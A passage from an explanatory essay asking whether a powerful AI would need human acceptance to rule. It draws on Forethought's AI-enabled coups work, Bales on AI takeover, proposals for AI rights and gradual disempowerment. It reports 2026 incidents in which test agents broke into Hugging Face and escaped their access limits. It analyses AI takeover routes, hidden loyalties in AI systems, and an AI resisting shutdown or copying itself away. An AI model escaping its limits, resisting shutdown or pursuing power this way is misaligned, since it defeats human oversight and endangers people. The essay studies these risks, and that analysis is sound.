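The allegations give a losing bidder a reason to doubt Diella's software, though they don't show that it is corrupt. He can't inspect the system, so he has to trust the people who maintain it. The digital expert Erjon Curraj told investigative journalists that even the most advanced AI depends on those who build it, supply its data and check its results, according to 24-ore's *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*.

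Diella's position reverses that of the Japanese emperor, who lent his authority to a more powerful shogun. Rama had both power and an electoral mandate, and he gave a title to a system that had neither. If he loses office, his successor can end Diella's appointment by switching it off.

### What the failures of 2026 cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

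In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Later that month an agent got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reports that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

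It is hard to say how much of this was caused by lost trust. A careful company might pause a model that escapes its limits even if no outsider heard about it. Investors don't seem to have been discouraged, since Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

The delays and inquiries hurt OpenAI. The agents lost only running time and access to tools, and nobody knows whether that matters to them. A senator would gain nothing useful by summoning an agent, and the company would pay any fine. A model also has less of a reputation to lose than its owner, because the company can retire it and release another under a new name. Customers will then judge the new model mostly by what they think of the company. Unlike Hardin's shopkeeper, a model that its owner plans to replace in six months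 may have no future business to protect by being honest.

### Recognised institutions or habit?

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance will not be enough to make people accept AI as an authority. His main example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and find an audience, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions much as a court would. Abiri thinks such a body can make moderation less arbitrary, but that it can't justify Meta having so much power over public debate.

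He proposes three principles for rules about AI:

- **Integration.** A body that people already recognise, such as a legislature or a regulator, makes the rules.
- **Familiarity.** It publishes the rules and the reasons for them in forms that people know and can follow.
- **Contestation.** Anyone who objects to a decision can get an impartial review within a fixed time, and the reviewer can put mistakes right.

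A woman whose benefits an AI has stopped would then know which law it applied, get a letter explaining the decision, and be able to take her case to a tribunal with access to the system's records. Experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia support part of this. Participants thought a human judge was fairer than an AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave the parties a hearing and its decisions were easier to understand.

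The opposing view is that people will get used to AI making decisions, whether or not anyone has authorised it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that AI systems already screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with little human involvement. They want new checks on this power, but their examples also show how far it can spread without such checks. Social media may support this view better than it supports Abiri's, because people complained about the platforms for years while billions kept using them every day.

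Abiri also cites a Chinese study that complicates his case. It found that legal formalities alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate, though fair treatment had a larger effect. A company or an AI might therefore gain some acceptance from a clear set of rules that outsiders had no say in. Abiri concedes this but thinks such acceptance is fragile, especially in democracies.

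England's school exams give some support to both sides. Exam boards use statistics to set grade boundaries every year, and few students object. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of teachers' proposed grades. Students protested, and the government abandoned the model's grades four days after releasing them. Ofqual was a recognised public body and had consulted people about its method, but a student who thought his grade was wrong had little chance of getting it reconsidered. In a normal year he could have asked for a second marking. Students may accept the usual statistics out of habit, or because they know they can appeal.

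Habit also takes time to produce a belief in someone's right to rule. Most of the successful conquerors needed decades, and ChatGPT has been available to the public for less than four years.

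## Would a sufficiently powerful AI need legitimacy at all?

An AI might not have to wait decades for people to accept it, because it might be able to rule without their help. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to carry them out and workers to produce what everyone lives on. Any of these people could refuse, so he had to keep enough of them willing. If machines did all three jobs, a ruler could stay in power even if everyone hated him.

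This argument does not contradict Hume. It replaces the guards, whose opinion a despot depended on, with machines that have no opinion of him.

### Robot soldiers

Hannah Arendt argues in *On Violence* (1969) that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their owners, who kept control because they were organised to support one another. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, since they might let one man with a push button "destroy whomever he pleased". Her shorter essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969) repeats a prediction that robot soldiers would soon make human soldiers obsolete.

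Arendt wrote that a man with robot soldiers could destroy people, not that he could govern them. In the same book she argues that violence can destroy power but never create it, because power in her sense is people acting together. A man with robot soldiers could empty a city, but he could not make its inhabitants run the waterworks carefully. She also suggests that Stalin's successors relaxed his terror because they saw that it would paralyze the whole country rather than provoke a revolt. A ruler with robot soldiers would still risk that paralysis unless he also had robot workers.

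In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz points out that a tyrant who uses military drones still depends on the people who build, program and maintain them. But he thinks an electrician can justify servicing a machine much more easily than a soldier can justify shooting a protester. A ruler who relies on drones may therefore get away with more than one who relies on soldiers.

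### AI-enabled coups

The research organisation Forethought has developed the argument furthest. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) observes that rulers' dependence on other people spreads power through society. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An AI workforce that obeyed only one person would remove this obstacle. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and then use them to close the legislature without persuading any officers.

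A leader attempting a coup with AI would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out of it. Strikes and civil disobedience might not stop him, since AI workers could replace the strikers. With AI workers, Wolfgang Kapp could have run Berlin's ministries in 1920 without the officials who refused to serve him. Later, the leader could also replace the people who had helped him.

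Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI systems will by then need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, and nobody knows whether they will. The scenario also depends on systems far more capable than today's and, for the most part, on armies and governments already using them.

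Forethought is mainly concerned with human leaders who use AI. An AI that gave the orders itself would lack an advantage that a president has, which is an office that entitles him to command the army. The AI would have to get control of the machines another way, such as by hacking them or working through a human leader. Forethought warns that someone could stage a coup using AI systems with hidden aims of their own, which might then take power from him.

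The proposed safeguards would restore some of the obstacles that soldiers used to provide. Governments would buy military AI from several developers, nobody would command enough of it to stage a coup, and developers would train the systems to obey the law even when a leader ordered them to break it.

### Which tasks need willing people?

Whether an AI could do without human acceptance depends on what it is trying to get done. It needs people's willing cooperation with a task only if all of these conditions hold:

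- **People must do it.** Machines can't yet do the task.
- **Their effort is hard to compel or check.** Threats and wages don't reliably produce good work, because nobody can easily tell good work from bad.
- **No substitute exists.** The AI has no stockpile, other method or other group of workers to fall back on.

Two strikes illustrate the last condition. In August 1981, most American air traffic controllers walked out. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who stayed at work kept enough flights going for the strike to fail. In May 1974, workers in Northern Ireland who opposed its new power-sharing government cut the electricity supply. The British army lacked the specialists to run the power stations, and the government fell within two weeks.

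The table applies the test to four tasks at three levels of automation. At the first level, AI can do most desk work, but people do nearly all physical work. At the second, robots do routine physical work, and people do repairs and anything unusual. At the third, machines do everything, including building and repairing other machines.

| Task | Desk work automated | Routine physical work automated | Everything automated |
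|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making | Needs willing people | Needs them for repairs and new plants | Does not need them |
| Power supply | Needs some | Needs them after storms and breakdowns | Does not need them |
| Policing | Needs willing officers and witnesses | Needs witnesses | Needs witnesses only where it can't watch |
| Courts | Need losers who accept rulings | The same, unless force is cheap | The same, unless force is cheap |

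Chip making meets all three conditions at the first level. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few plants in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. An engineer who notices a process drifting slightly can report it or say nothing, and a guard watching him would not know he had withheld anything. But existing chips keep working for years, so an AI with plenty of them could survive a long dispute with the engineers.

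Power supply is easier to check, because it is obvious when the power is off. Wages and threats may therefore work better here, and a data centre can have its own generators. But anyone who knows how to run a power station also knows how to wreck it.

Police officers decide which streets to walk down and what to overlook, so a commander needs their goodwill if they are to do more than appear to police. Robots could take over the patrols, but the robots would still depend on people to report what they had seen wherever surveillance could not replace witnesses.

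Courts are the odd case because, although a program could write the rulings even at the first level, a ruling settles a dispute only if the loser obeys it or somebody makes him. If two neighbours go to court over a boundary wall, the AI can't accept the ruling for them. It can only do without their acceptance by posting a robot beside the wall for as long as they both live there. At the third level the robot might cost very little, and if the AI doesn't care who owns the wall, it doesn't need a court.

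So once machines can do everything, the replacement argument seems right about things an AI wants to make, but less clearly right about things it wants people to do. Until then, the AI needs willing people, but not necessarily people who think it has a right to rule. A chip engineer may consider it a usurper and still do careful work because he is well paid and proud of the job, though he does have to trust it to pay him.

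### The way to the top

An AI would need people most while it was still gaining power. It would start out as software on somebody else's computers, and people could switch those computers off or refuse to build more.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks how people would be affected if AI systems gained a great deal of power. He describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI can overpower people but still benefits from their labour or has reason to fear them. An AI in this zone has a motive to control people, by force or otherwise. A weaker AI can't control them, and a much stronger one may have no reason to. Bales adds that the zone may not exist, because any AI able to overpower people might already be able to do their work better than they can.

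People could bargain early on, while the AI still needed them, as Parliament did with the Tudors. But Parliament's concessions lasted because later kings still needed taxes. Hardin's shopkeeper stays honest to keep his customers, whereas an AI that promised in its first year to respect people's rights would have little reason to keep the promise in its twentieth, when it no longer needed people. People would have to keep control of something the AI still needed, such as the chip plants, and refuse every offer to automate them.

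The bargaining period might also be short. Forethought points out that building an army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people. With automated factories, someone might build one quickly and in secret.

An AI would need people while it was gaining power, but that need protects them only if they notice in time and don't sell their advantage.

### Rivals abroad

An AI that controlled one country would still face the others, some with nuclear weapons. To deal with their governments, it would need a reputation for keeping its agreements more than it would need legitimacy, since governments often trade with rulers they regard as usurpers. Legitimacy could still matter if a rival wanted an excuse to invade, or recognised the old government in exile.

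People inside the country might benefit from such rivalries. Bales notes that people would use whatever AI systems they still controlled to resist an AI that attacked them, and that if several AIs competed for power, people might ally with some against others. Suppose two AIs each have a strength of 100 and people have a strength of 5. Whichever AI people join has the advantage, 105 to 100, so both have a reason to seek their support. If one AI grows to 200, people can't change the result by joining the other, and neither AI has much reason to offer them anything. Even a weak population can therefore get good terms from rival AIs, but only while the rivals stay evenly matched and don't make a deal with each other.

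### Would the machines obey?

Hume's puzzle also applies to an AI with a robot army. One program in one data centre can't overpower ten thousand armed robots, any more than the sultan could overpower his mamluks, so its power over them depends on their obedience.

An AI could try to make its robots loyal by running copies of itself in them. Whether this works depends on the AI's goals. If it wants the world to contain as many solar panels as possible, every copy wants that too, and it doesn't matter which one gives the orders. But if it wants to be in charge, each copy may want power for itself, which would make the copies rivals. Copies may also come to differ if they learn from different experiences or if somebody retrains some of them.

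An AI could check its subordinates more thoroughly than a king can check his, by reading their records and testing each one in thousands of invented situations. But Forethought thinks secret loyalties in advanced AI may be extremely hard to detect, and an AI inspecting its own subordinates could have the same difficulty, especially if some were as clever as it was.

Identical soldiers also share the same weaknesses. A message that turns one copy will probably turn all of them, whereas an enemy who bribes the captain of a fort gets only that fort. An army of copies might therefore have no deserters for years and then change sides within hours. Forethought similarly argues that if AI from a single developer designs most military systems, those systems may share the same flaws, and a hacker could seize a great many at once.

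AIs with different aims would need a way to agree on whom to obey. They might use a rule or a record of kept promises, much as the commander of the provincial fort relied on the coronation. This could amount to a kind of legitimacy among machines, but it would not necessarily help people. The arrangement that Arendt's slave owners all respected did nothing for the slaves.

### When force is cheap

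Even a ruler who doesn't need acceptance may prefer it because it costs less than force. In the earlier tax example, the resented ruler spent 1.5 million crowns to collect 10 million, and the accepted one spent 500,000. If an AI did the auditing and judging for a hundredth of the price, those costs would fall to 15,000 and 5,000 crowns. Acceptance would still cost a third as much as force, but it would save only 10,000 crowns instead of a million. If parliament wanted road repairs worth 2 million in return for its approval, the AI would have no financial reason to agree.

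Wealth also makes acceptance more affordable. If the AI also raises the country's revenue from 10 million crowns to 1 billion, the roads cost 0.2 per cent of revenue instead of 20 per cent. If refusing to repair them adds a 1 per cent chance of a revolt that destroys a year's revenue, that risk costs 10 million crowns on average. The repairs cost only 2 million, so the AI should make them.

This is a reasonable argument for being kind to people when they can do some damage, but the same reasoning could also favor harming them. If people might one day build a rival AI, an AI could remove the risk by keeping them happy, locking them up or killing them, and keeping them happy may not be the easiest option. Violence is risky because a failed attempt would turn everyone against the AI, but this matters less as the AI's advantage grows.

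### Gaining property instead of power

An AI could try to get what it wants by trade instead. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should allow this by letting human-level AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can.

Under current law, an AI system is the property of a company, which has good reason to shut it down or retrain it if their goals differ. This gives the AI reason to resist, and people reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does. The payoffs below are invented.

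| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the peace** | 3 each | AI 0, people 4 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 4, people 0 | 1 each |

If people keep the peace, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. People are in the same position, so both attack and get 1 each, although both could have had 3.

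Threatening the AI with punishment does little, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would work. People could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable, and any gain it gave one side would be a loss to the other. The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

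They could, however, make many small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug, and courts could enforce each one. If years of such trade added 10 to each side's payoff when both kept the peace, each would get 13 from peace and still only 4 from a surprise attack. Each side would then do better to keep the peace unless it thought the other was at least 90% likely to attack.

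With these numbers, peace is better for the AI than attacking only if its gain from trade stays above 1. If the gain drops to 0.5, peace gives the AI 3.5 and attacking gives it 4. So people must have something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein reply that people can keep a *comparative* advantage even if AI is better at everything. Suppose a machine can either earn 1,000 crowns an hour designing medicines or inspect ten pipes in that hour. Each pipe it inspects costs it 100 crowns in lost earnings, so it gains by paying a slower human plumber 50 crowns a pipe.

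The argument from comparative advantage works while machines are scarce. If the AI can build another robot that inspects pipes for 2 crowns each, a plumber can't charge more than 2 and may not be able to live on that. Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that the trade is large enough to feed people or keep the peace.

Other critics worry that giving an AI rights would stop people from switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts balance conflicting rights all the time, and that a powerful AI may be less inclined to cooperate with people who treat it as an object they can delete. The second point is strongest for an AI that people could no longer switch off easily. If they still could, a week-long hearing might give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere.

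*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AIs inalienable ownership of the computing power they run on and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might sign such a contract while it was weak and break it later. Part of the reply is that AIs would want the contract as protection from one another. That gives them a good reason to respect each other's property, but a weaker reason to include people, who might not threaten any of them.

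Salib and Goldstein do not claim that rights would remove the danger, and they discuss when to grant them and what duties to impose on AIs. Their proposal would make an AI more dependent on acceptance than a conqueror is, because a title deed, unlike stolen gold, is worth something only if courts and buyers recognise it.

Owning property does not in itself give the owner authority, so an AI that owned half the farmland in a country would have no right to pass the country's laws. It could still lobby for a say in them, and a small share of power can grow, as Hume noted of the House of Commons.

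### Losing control without a seizure

People might also hand over control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies therefore have to offer people jobs they will take and goods they want to buy.

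As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, this dependence gradually weakens. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Unions lose their leverage because employers can do without their members. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. The companies that profit can spend some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

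In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state benefits but have less and less influence on what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though their country is richer than ever.

An AI needs no legitimacy of its own if it acts for an institution that people already accept. If a town council lets a program allocate its housing, tenants obey because they accept the council. The council keeps its legal right to take the job back, but after twenty years it may have nobody left who could do it. Rost observes that legislatures can safely hand powers to bodies such as central banks because they can judge the results and revoke the arrangement. A far more capable agent could reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislature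 much better than the legislature understood it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If the decaying institutions include those that keep chip plants and power stations running, progress in AI might stop first. This objection is stronger against scenarios of general collapse than against the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, where the economy may thrive by the usual measures.

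Oil states offer a rough test of the claim about taxes. Many governments that live on oil money largely ignore their citizens, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that people who want to keep their influence should secure it before the money arrives. However, Norwegians still do most of the work in Norway, and no country has yet tried to stay democratic after its people's labour stopped mattering.

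### Governing people or doing without them

Bales argues that a powerful AI wouldn't necessarily leave people powerless, even though these scenarios can make that outcome seem obvious, because "power" has two meanings. *Power to* is the ability to get things done, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. A scientist who cures a cancer gets rich, and her patients can do more too. *Power over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if it is illegitimate, those under it lose something. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power *to*, since money and computers help with almost any goal. Showing that people would lose by it requires a further argument.

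He distinguishes three things that people might lose:

- their freedom from illegitimate control;
- their ability to build a decent life;
- their influence over the direction of civilisation.

AI systems might fill the galaxy and leave people in charge of most of the Earth. People could then have good lives and govern themselves but have no say in what happened elsewhere.

How much people lost would depend largely on the AI's goals. An AI that only wants to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute has little use for the world's farmland, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, forever, might always have a use for more resources. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and have goals of the second kind, but that the arguments for expecting this are speculative. He also mentions that many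 systems with modest goals might together do something none of them intended, but his analysis doesn't cover that possibility.

Whether the AI needs legitimacy also depends on its aims. If it only wants to cover the Sahara with solar panels, and has machines to do it, it can ignore what people think unless they get in the way. If they do, it can buy them off, fence them out or kill them, none of which requires them to believe it has a right to rule. Arendt's man with the push button doesn't need that belief either.

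An AI that wants to govern people needs them to do things, such as vaccinate their children and stop fighting their neighbours over walls. With enough robots it could force them to, perhaps with little effort, but they might obey only while the threat lasted, as in Soviet Ukraine. If they accepted its rule, it would not have to keep threatening them.

If an AI wants people to run their own lives well, force is even less useful. A robot can hold a child still for an injection, but it can't make her parents take an interest in her schoolwork. An AI that wanted people to sincerely approve of its rule would need their acceptance however many robots it had, because that acceptance would be its goal. Like Nero with his audiences, it would also have trouble telling whether the approval was real.
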